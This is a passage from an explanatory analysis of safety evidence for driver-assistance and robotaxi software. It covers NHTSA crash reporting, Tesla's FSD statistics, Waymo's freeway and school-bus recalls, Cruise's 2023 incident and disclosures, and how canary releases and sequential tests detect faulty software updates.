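The second finding is that there may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined. The nine known cases would suggest a total of about 15 if Tesla found 60% of the relevant crashes, or about 30 if it found 30%.

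In this case, the company's internal handling of crash reports was weak. Even if a driver reports a collision promptly and accurately, the developer will not connect it with similar crashes unless its records consistently identify which system was in use. Expanding the beta adds crashes to those records without making them easier to search.

### What outsiders can learn from crash reports

NHTSA's first four cases came from its Standing General Order, which has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. For driver assistance, it covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software handed back control just before impact. A company must report a covered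 crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

The reports show that a serious crash happened and that driver assistance was in use, but not that driver assistance caused the crash. They also can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers with good remote data collection may report more crashes simply because they learn of more. Other manufacturers may never learn of a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner contacts them.

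Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert is critical of Tesla but acknowledges that its customers probably drive more miles with such systems than any other manufacturer's. The 85% figure is therefore not evidence that Tesla's software is worse.

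The 2025 amendment narrowed which crashes companies must report. Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA First Report on Autonomous Driving Releases Data, Raises New Questions* describes the earlier rule, under which a driver-assistance crash was also reportable if a vehicle needed towing. Since June 2025, the towing criterion has applied only to automated driving systems. If a Tesla on FSD hits a guardrail in fog and has to be towed, Tesla no longer has to report the crash unless an airbag deployed or someone went to hospital. Lambert found that the monthly count kept reaching new records, but a fall in the count after June 2025 could come from the rule change rather than the software.

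Despite speculation about a full repeal, the amendment kept the Order's basic structure while significantly easing some duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The current version runs for three years from April 2025. In 2026 NHTSA sought to extend the data collection, calling the reports "a primary source of information" about potential defects. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the extension. The IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded research institute, points out that no other national rule requires reporting crashes of vehicles with driving automation.

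The public sees less of each crash report than NHTSA does, because a company may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Lambert found that Tesla redacts all three on virtually every report, including 99.9% of the narratives, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Those four evidently manage without withholding the whole account, although a company can have a legitimate interest in protecting technical details.

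The narrative and software version are the most important fields for crashes in poor visibility. An outsider who can't read the narrative may have no way to tell that the sun was in the cameras. Outsiders also need the version to check whether crashes stopped after an update, or even whether the driver was using FSD or Autopilot.

Reporters have recovered a little of this by matching the city, time and vehicle in the redacted reports with local news. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) identified one fatal crash this way, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more. The method depends on press coverage, so it works best for fatal crashes. It would probably miss a crash in fog that injured someone but wasn't in the news.

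### Tesla's comparison with the average driver

Tesla publishes much more favourable figures. In February 2026 it reported one major collision for every 5.3 million miles on FSD, compared with a US average of one for every 660,000 miles. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the FSD figure is based on 830 collisions, which implies about 4.4 billion miles. By July the FSD figure had risen to 5.5 million miles, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last two rows below come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

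| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD | 5.5 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

Tesla calculates the US average by dividing the total vehicle miles driven in the country by the estimated number of vehicles in police-recorded crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla chose these crashes as the closest match in severity to its own major collisions, which it associates with the deployment of airbags or other restraints.

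Tesla's figures and the US average count crashes differently. Suppose two cars collide, one needs towing, and only that car's airbags deploy. The US calculation counts both cars. If the other car were a Tesla on FSD, a test based on airbag deployment would not count it as having had a major collision. This makes the US average look worse by comparison. Unreported crashes make it look better, because the US figure leaves out crashes that police never recorded, while a Tesla can transmit data about its own. Tesla acknowledges that such differences may skew the average in either direction.

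The choice of method can change the figures substantially. Tesla's first detailed report gave 2.9 million miles for FSD and 505,000 for the US average, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Within months, the US figure had risen 31%. American drivers cannot have improved that much that quickly, so nearly all of the change must come from the calculation. A letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey refers to a "revised Tesla methodology" behind a claim of "85% less crashes".

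Vehicle age also complicates the comparison. *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (The News International, 2026) notes that the average American car is older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety technologies. Tesla's own figures suggest how much of the gap is unrelated to FSD. A Tesla on FSD goes 8.3 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, while a manually driven Tesla with active safety features goes 3.3 times as far. By these figures, a Tesla on FSD goes about 2.5 times as far between major collisions as a manually driven one with those features.

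Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid" one, and it is clearly better than the comparison with the US average. Both sides use the same makes of car and the same crash data, so most of the objections about vehicle age and crash definitions no longer apply. Tesla argues that the US average merely reinforces the conclusion.

The mix of roads could still distort the result. Suppose FSD and manual drivers are equally safe on each kind of road, with one major collision per 8 million miles on highways and one per 2 million miles elsewhere. If 58% of FSD miles but only 30% of manual miles are on highways, FSD will average 3.5 million miles between collisions and manual drivers 2.6 million. FSD would look 37% better only because more of its miles are on highways.

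Tesla has a partial answer to this. *Article 39*, its evidence for European regulators, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features and finds 40–69% fewer major collisions across all road classes. A difference in the share of highway driving alone cannot produce that result. But the comparison does not account for conditions within a road class. If drivers switch FSD off when fog comes in, the most dangerous miles count as manual driving. Tesla also cannot use its US average to check the split between highways and other roads, because it estimated that split from its own manually driven cars.

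Like all supervised miles, these reflect how closely drivers watch the road as well as how the software performs. InsideEVs has asked for the number of times drivers had to take over to avoid a hazard, which would help separate the two. Tesla's public statements may also affect how attentive drivers are. When a user asked whether texting was possible on one version, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the post.

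*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review in which researchers said the figures Tesla showed Swedish and Dutch regulators were misleading. That criticism is fair for the comparison with the US average but less convincing for the comparison within Tesla's fleet, which is evidence of a real but smaller benefit.

Tesla's newer European figures add little because the sample is small. FSD covered 41.9 million kilometres of highway in five EU countries without a major collision, and Tesla described it as 8.5 times as safe as manual driving with active safety features. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one major collision per 14 million kilometres. Deriving a specific ratio such as 8.5 from zero collisions requires a further assumption.

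Tesla's American record also shows signs of getting worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026, 414 of them off the highway. Both highway and non-highway crashes more than doubled in a year, and Motorhead argues that they grew faster than mileage. But the non-highway share of FSD miles also rose, from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. This shift could account for part of the decline in safety even if the software had not changed.

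### How a good average can hide a dangerous condition

Even if Tesla's average is exactly right, FSD could still be dangerous in glare, fog and dust. If the cameras were badly impaired for one mile in every thousand, a billion miles of FSD driving would include a million such miles.

| Conditions | Miles | Major collisions | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear enough | 999 million | 173 | 5.8 million |
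| Cameras badly impaired | 1 million | 9 | 110,000 |
| All driving | 1 billion | 182 | 5.5 million |

The average matches Tesla's July figure. But when the cameras are impaired, major collisions are 50 times as frequent as in FSD driving overall and six times as frequent as the US average.

If an update doubled the danger in poor visibility, total collisions would rise from 182 to 191, and the average distance between them would fall from 5.5 million miles to about 5.2 million. Chance commonly moves a total of that size by about 13 either way, so nobody could be confident from the average that anything had changed. A perfect fix would be just as hard to detect. The average is a reasonable guide to whether supervised FSD is beneficial overall, but it is nearly useless for finding or monitoring a hazard present in a thousandth of the miles driven.

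In another post that NHTSA has asked about, Tesla went much further, saying that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". That pace is about 206 million miles a day. Drivers averaged a little over 20 million a day on FSD in early 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada, so people must have driven most of those miles by hand. Manual driving can supply video of rare situations for training, but it does not test how FSD responds to them. The nine crashes also happened in conditions that NHTSA describes as relatively common, such as glare, fog and airborne dust.

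The example uses invented numbers because the real rate depends on how far FSD drives with impaired cameras. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but those figures will not separate driving in clear conditions from driving in fog. The agency has also asked how many scenes with fog, glare or dust Tesla used to test its detection system, and how often the system missed a degraded view or raised a false alarm. These results may be more useful because Tesla can measure the error rates on recorded video without waiting for more crashes.

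## Driverless taxi fleets at Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. It operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Tesla runs a smaller service called Robotaxi. Both companies operate the cars themselves, so they avoid several of the difficulties of running a beta in customers' cars. The operator can record every trip, knows which software each car is running, and can keep the whole fleet off a certain kind of road while it works on a fault.

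Driverless miles test the software alone, but no driver is there to prevent a crash. If safety drivers had been catching 999 of every 1,000 dangerous mistakes, removing them could raise the crash rate a thousandfold. A company therefore needs much better software before it can remove its safety drivers.

Waymo's recalls give a rough idea of how fast its fleet has grown. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covered 672 cars, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 that had run software from before November 2024. By November 2026 the figure was 4,488. A larger fleet encounters more situations, but its cars share much of their software, so they can repeat the same mistake within hours of each other.

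### Waymo's expansion onto freeways

Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities* describes a staged release, starting with riders who had opted in to new features, with wider access to follow. The cars used the same software and sensors as on city streets, and Waymo supplemented its city driving experience with closed-course tests and simulation.

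| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| 11 April 2026 | One car enters a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do so in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
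| 6 November | Waymo releases another update |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, and the amended version that NHTSA received on 2 July. In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones separating a closed lane from an open one. A passenger in one of these cars, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said the car "started freaking out" as it neared the merge. The dated entries add up to 13, but Waymo also referred to "other events", so 13 is a minimum.

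Waymo recognised the problem quickly. Its safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries nine days after the first one, and the company restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area entries. After the fatal FSD crash in low visibility, Tesla took at least seven months to start work on an update. Waymo could also act on every car at once, and it had no other owners to notify because it owns the whole fleet.

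Even so, the fleet repeated the mistake before the company could respond. The 13 entries happened on three days, which suggests that several cars made the same error at the same closure. They therefore provide much less information than 13 independent failures would. If each day's entries were at the same place, a system that closed that stretch of freeway to the fleet after the first entry could have prevented up to ten of the others. The system would have needed a way to detect the first error, though, because a car that fails to recognise a construction zone has nothing to trigger an alarm.

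Incidents in early November led to California's ban. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press. The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic across the freeway. The California DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway driving elsewhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars continued to use California's surface streets.

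One of the two recalls of 19 November concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The three cars near Burlingame are probably among the eight. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

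The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating its cars for this fault by 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

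The June recall covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. These were then the only ones able to use freeways without a driver, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes them as all of Waymo's fifth-generation robotaxis. The November recalls covered 4,488 cars from both the fifth and sixth generations. The difference of 617 may not equal the number of sixth-generation cars, because Waymo may have added fifth-generation cars after 19 May, the last production date in the June recall. An entry in The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, indicates that some news reports in November still used the June figure.

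### Why the June remedy did not hold

Waymo had traced the problem to software that sometimes did not recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update was meant to improve recognition, give construction zones a higher priority, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

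This remedy was partly too narrow. Police can close a freeway lane using moving cars, without cones or construction signs, and software that has become better at spotting roadworks may be no better at recognising this kind of closure. The November recall therefore refers to closed lanes in general. But the remedy's narrow scope can't be the whole explanation, because the three cars near Burlingame entered an ordinary construction closure, and the three on 9 November drove into lanes coned off for construction.

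New vehicles may have contributed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the incidents in October and November involved both generations of the driving system. The sixth generation had no driverless freeway record in June, so evidence that the remedy worked on older cars would have applied to it only in part. But fifth-generation cars were also involved, so the remedy was incomplete even on the cars Waymo had designed it for.

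The remedy may have worked for a while. Between 11 April and 18 May, Waymos entered closures on three days out of 38. At that rate, the 98 days from the resumption of freeway driving to 1 October would have included about eight such days, and the chance of none would have been roughly one in 2,000. If there were no entries over the summer, the remedy probably prevented many, and then something changed in the autumn, such as the amount of freeway driving, the vehicles or the layout of the closures. If there were summer entries that the November recall does not list, the remedy may have achieved very little.

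Waymo could replay its recordings of the spring entries to check whether the new software handles them correctly, but those recordings came from only a few closures. Passing this test would show that the software can handle those arrangements of signs and cones. It would be much weaker evidence that the software can handle a different arrangement that a road crew sets up in October.

The update of 6 November failed within three days. Its aim, quoted by Wilkins, was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which suggests that Waymo was trying to keep cars away from closures rather than make them better at handling them. That is a sensible temporary measure when the company knows where the closures are. But crews also close lanes at short notice, such as after a crash, and cars then have to recognise the closure themselves.

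### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo has good evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers do on city streets. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers its driverless miles through January 2025. The researchers work for Waymo, but the study is peer-reviewed and takes its crash data from the reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Its baseline is human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places, which is a much closer match than Tesla's comparison with the US average.

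Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, deployed an airbag or were suspected of causing a serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer involving a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer involving an airbag deployment (76–98%). None of the 11 crash types in the study was significantly more common for Waymo. Rivers mentions the company's more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

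The study's data end before Waymo opened freeways to the public, so they provide almost no evidence about freeway construction zones. They also cover only 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for deaths requires.

Even a crash study that included freeways would have missed the closed-lane problem, because none of the 11 incidents in the November recall caused a collision. Eleven incidents are also too few to establish how dangerous it is to enter a closed lane. With no collisions in 11 entries, the true chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 24%, and it could be higher still because several of the cars probably met the same conditions.

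The number of closures a fleet has encountered is a more useful measure of exposure here than the number of miles it has driven. Suppose a car encounters a closed lane once every 5,000 freeway miles. A fleet would then encounter 200 closures in a million freeway miles, and if its cars handled all of them correctly, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1.5%. If those 200 encounters involved only 20 distinct closures, each passed by ten cars, the effective bound would be closer to 14%. Another 50 million miles on city streets would not improve either bound.

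As with FSD in fog, a fleet with such a failure could still have an excellent average safety record. Suppose its cars enter one in every 100 closed lanes they meet, and one in 20 of those entries injures somebody. That comes to one injury crash every 10 million freeway miles. The human rate in Kalra and Paddock's paper is about one reported injury every 1.3 million miles. The fleet could keep driving into groups of road workers, which very few human drivers do, and still be several times safer than people overall.

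Waymo's supporters can fairly reply that the cars should be judged by the total number of people hurt, and that keeping them off the road could lead to more deaths. This is a strong argument against banning them from city streets, where the evidence comes from, but a much weaker one for freeways, where Waymo had a much shorter record of public service and its cars had repeated the same failure near people working on foot. California's restriction reflected this difference by leaving the city service alone.

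### Failures in other new settings

Flooded roads produced a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, describes how a Waymo on a higher-speed road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it might be unable to cross. A fleet could drive for years in dry cities without revealing this fault. The same software can then fail in the first storm after the fleet expands to a wetter city or to faster roads.

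Drivers must treat a stopped school bus differently from other stopped vehicles, because children may be crossing when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then set off again too early. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025.

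A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. The update therefore did not eliminate the fault. But it was in place for most of the 2025–26 school year, while Waymo's service was growing, so most incidents could have come afterward even if the rate had fallen.

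Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is mildly encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to see the violation and pursue it. Monthly counts of how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed would be much better evidence.

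Waymo should be able to produce such a count from its recordings, but even a complete recording does not show which of the software's decisions were mistakes. When the software misjudges a closed lane or wrongly decides that it may pass a bus, the log may look like that of a normal trip. The company needs a separate detector, a human reviewer or an outside report to find the error. Failures of a kind that nobody has thought of are hard to search for, so a company can still learn from a bystander's video about an error that was already in its own data.

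### Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles

Tesla's head of AI said on the company's 22 July 2026 earnings call that its Robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, this record is compatible with a rate as high as one notable incident per 127,000 miles.

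By Tesla's estimate, the average American vehicle has one major collision per 660,000 miles. A fleet with that rate would average 0.58 major collisions over 380,000 miles and would have a 56% chance of having none. A fleet three times as dangerous would still have about an 18% chance of having none. Tesla would need about 2 million miles without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than the average.

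This assumes that "notable" means about the same as "major collision". The evidence is weaker if only injuries count, because human drivers would have about a 75% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a reported injury. It would be much stronger if Tesla had counted every minor scrape. Tesla's claim would be more useful if the company stated the threshold, the number of incidents below it, and whether the count includes violations that did not end in a crash. If only crashes are notable, a car could enter closed lanes or pass school buses, as Waymo's did, without those violations being counted.

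A complaint about Tesla's own cars shows why the definition matters, because Tesla might not count speeding in a school zone as a notable incident, although parents at the school probably would. In September 2026, somebody petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. The agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition, so the speeding is still an allegation.

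Tesla has also changed the vehicle since making the claim. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Among other things, the agency is considering how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some of those standards do not apply.

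The commercial Cybercab service started six weeks after the earnings call, so it contributed nothing to the 380,000 miles. How much of that record applies to the Cybercab depends on how closely its software, cameras and handling resemble those of the Model Y, the other car in the Robotaxi fleet. A Cybercab passenger also has no brake pedal to press if the software fails. NHTSA gives the same estimate of 1,000 vehicles for Cybercabs alone and for Cybercabs and Model Ys together, so the figure is too rough for calculating how fast the fleet is accumulating miles.

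### Cruise and what regulators were shown

An operator that holds all the recordings has a lot of control over what regulators learn. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, grew quickly in San Francisco in 2023. In August, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides across the city at all hours. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the state's DMV asked it to halve its fleet there.

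On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's own staff knew about the dragging by the next morning.

Cruise omitted the dragging from its first written reports to NHTSA. Its staff played the video for officials but did not describe the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of the video clearly. The DMV learned what happened from another agency, obtained the full video on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise soon halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

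Public use revealed an unusual failure that few private tests would have included. But for more than a week, the DMV let Cruise operate based on an incomplete account of it. The DMV did not know about the car's second movement, so it could not ask whether other cars would do the same, or limit the service until Cruise had fixed the problem.

Waymo's disclosures in 2026 were much more useful. In its June recall, Waymo gave the dates, cities and causes of the construction-zone entries and described the remedy. When more cars entered construction zones in November, the DMV could see that a known failure had returned. It told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the new incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" taken after the 18 May incidents. It required Waymo to correct the problem effectively before returning to the freeways.

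## How a canary release tests new software

Waymo's June update is hard to judge partly because, once every car had it, no cars still ran the old software on the same freeways for comparison. A canary release allows that comparison by giving the new version to only a small share of users or machines at first. The name comes from the caged birds that miners used to detect gas. Online services have good reason to test changes this way. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its workbook for engineers who keep services running, attributes most of the company's incidents to new software or new settings.

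### One release from start to finish

Suppose a web service handles 100,000 sessions a minute, and its developer has a new version that has passed every internal test. The developer gives the new version to a random 1% of users. Another random 1% stay on the old version as the control group. Engineers call this comparison of randomly assigned groups an A/B test. If a network fault slows the whole service, it slows both groups, so engineers don't mistake it for a problem with the new version. Comparing the new version with earlier figures lacks this protection. After a Monday release, for example, engineers might be comparing a business day with a weekend.

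A canary release limits the damage a faulty version can do by sending it only a small share of traffic. In Google's example, the faulty version fails 20% of the requests it handles, but it handles only 5% of traffic, so it causes 1% of all requests to fail. That low overall rate can also hide the fault, because engineers who watch only the total may mistake 1% for ordinary noise, so they have to record errors separately for each version.

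The developer then chooses what to measure. Google recommends a few measures, perhaps a dozen at most, that reflect problems users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good candidates, but processor use is not, since it can rise without affecting anyone.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the program of the same name that makes this comparison at Google. The tool that installs the new version specifies the two groups and the period to compare. For each measure, the service fetches data from both groups and applies a statistical test, such as one for whether the canary's crash rate is significantly higher. Each test passes or fails, and a single failure normally fails the whole release. The installation tool then widens the release, rolls it back or alerts an engineer. In practice the service needs at least five minutes of data. In 2018 it was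 evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

Because one failed check can stop a release, each added measure raises the chance of stopping a harmless one. With 12 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of harmless releases would fail. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the developer would have to set each check's rate at about 0.4%, which would make the checks less sensitive. Engineers who see false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which users of the service ignored a failed canary and pushed out a broken release. The service reduces false alarms by discounting failures that were typical of similar past releases, but if an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually treats that release's behaviour as normal.

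How long a canary runs also matters, because some faults appear only under certain conditions. Performance faults typically appear under heavy load, so a one-hour canary in the middle of the night could easily miss them. Google suggests widening the release in stages. The first stage is small and relies on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes. Later stages include enough users to make noisier measures informative.

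Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They add that teams that don't use it have noticeably more such outages, though those teams may differ in other ways. The service's developers considered measuring the benefit directly by ignoring some failed canaries, but they did not expect a clear answer because outages vary so much in severity.

### How many users a canary needs

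The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Developers commonly aim for 80% power with a 5% false-alarm rate. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, a guide based on software releases at Microsoft, give an approximate formula for the number of users needed in each group:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the measure across users, and δ is the change in its average that the developer wants to detect. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many users.

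Suppose the old version of the web service crashes in one session in 1,000. The canary and the control group each handle 1,000 sessions a minute, and we assume for simplicity that each session comes from a different user. For a crash with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), and the table uses the average of the two groups' variances. The last row needs a different calculation because the failure is so rare.

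| Effect of the new version | Users needed in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes rise from 0.1% to 0.5% | 3,000 | 3 minutes |
| Crashes rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 24,000 | 24 minutes |
| Crashes rise from 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.7 million | 28 hours |
| Data loss rises from zero to one in a million | 6.7 million | 4.7 days |

A surge in crashes is obvious within minutes, but the data loss is much harder to detect. A one-hour canary would include 60,000 sessions, with only a 6% chance that even one would lose data. If the developer then released the version to everyone, about 144 users a day would lose data.

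One loss in the canary and none in the control group would also be weak statistical evidence. If both versions were equally likely to lose data, the first loss would fall in the canary half the time. The first five would all fall there only one time in 32, so five losses in the canary and none in the control group would bring the false-alarm rate below 5%. An 80% chance of seeing at least five requires about 6.7 million sessions. An engineer should investigate a single unexplained loss without waiting for four more, but somebody has to notice it first. Automatic checks may not help much, because Google's service makes relative comparisons, which Davidovič and Beyer say work extremely poorly when a measure is normally zero.

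With half of all users in the canary, the wait for the data loss would fall to a little over two hours, and about seven users would lose data either way. But any common fault in the same release would affect 50 times as many people before the developer could respond, so a larger canary is a risky way to look for rare failures.

### Checking early without raising false alarms

These sample sizes assume that the developer runs each test once, at a time chosen in advance. That schedule is hard to keep when a faulty version may be harming users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) found that developers at Netflix reran such tests during a canary, hoping to catch problems early.

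Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Even when two versions are identical, the measured difference between them moves above and below zero as data arrive. A 5% test sets limits that this difference has a 5% chance of exceeding at one chosen moment. Checking thousands of times gives it far more chances to exceed a limit, and a developer who stops the first time it does won't see it return within the limits.

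Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canary releases in which both groups ran identical software. They tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 in each group. Two standard tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% gave 64 and 57 false alarms. The sequential test they designed for continuous checking gave none.

The sequential test compares whole distributions rather than averages. A new version of a video app might leave the average waiting time unchanged while making a few viewers wait much longer. For each group, the test plots the share of observations at or below every possible value and draws a band around that curve to allow for chance. If the developer will look only once, after n observations, the band extends this far on either side:

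√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

Here α is the accepted chance that the true curve lies outside the band. To keep that chance below α however often the developer looks, the test uses a wider band:

0.85 √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)

The developer can stop as soon as the bands for the two groups separate at any point, but this test is less sensitive at any single moment than the ordinary one. With 5,000 observations and α at 5%, its band is about twice as wide, so a developer who will look only once should use the ordinary test.

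Netflix used the method on real releases. In one, viewers waited longer for videos to start after pressing play, and the test detected the change in about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug prevented playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts in about 11 seconds. Netflix's existing procedure would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases. Much of the gain comes from being able to check the results immediately, since an ordinary test scheduled for the right moment could also have caught these faults quickly. These two successes don't establish how often the method misses a fault.

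A canary that finds no problem also needs a stopping rule, or it could run indefinitely. Lindon and colleagues let the developer stop once the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points and 95% confidence, their formula requires at most about 330,000 observations in each group. Even then, a release could pass while causing a serious delay for nearly one viewer in 50. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure would require a canary too large to run.

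### Random assignment and volunteers

Many companies release software first to people who ask for it. Microsoft groups users into "rings" and releases each new version to the smallest ring first and the largest last. Xia and colleagues give typical figures.

| Ring | Users | Time in ring | Change sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | About 10% |
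| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | 1–3% |
| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | 0.5% or less |

In a traditional phased rollout, everyone in a ring receives the new version, and developers read the feedback and compare measures before and after. Xia and colleagues say this method reliably detects only changes of about 10% or more. Microsoft's "controlled rollout" randomly assigns people within each ring to the new or old version, which can reveal changes of less than 1%.

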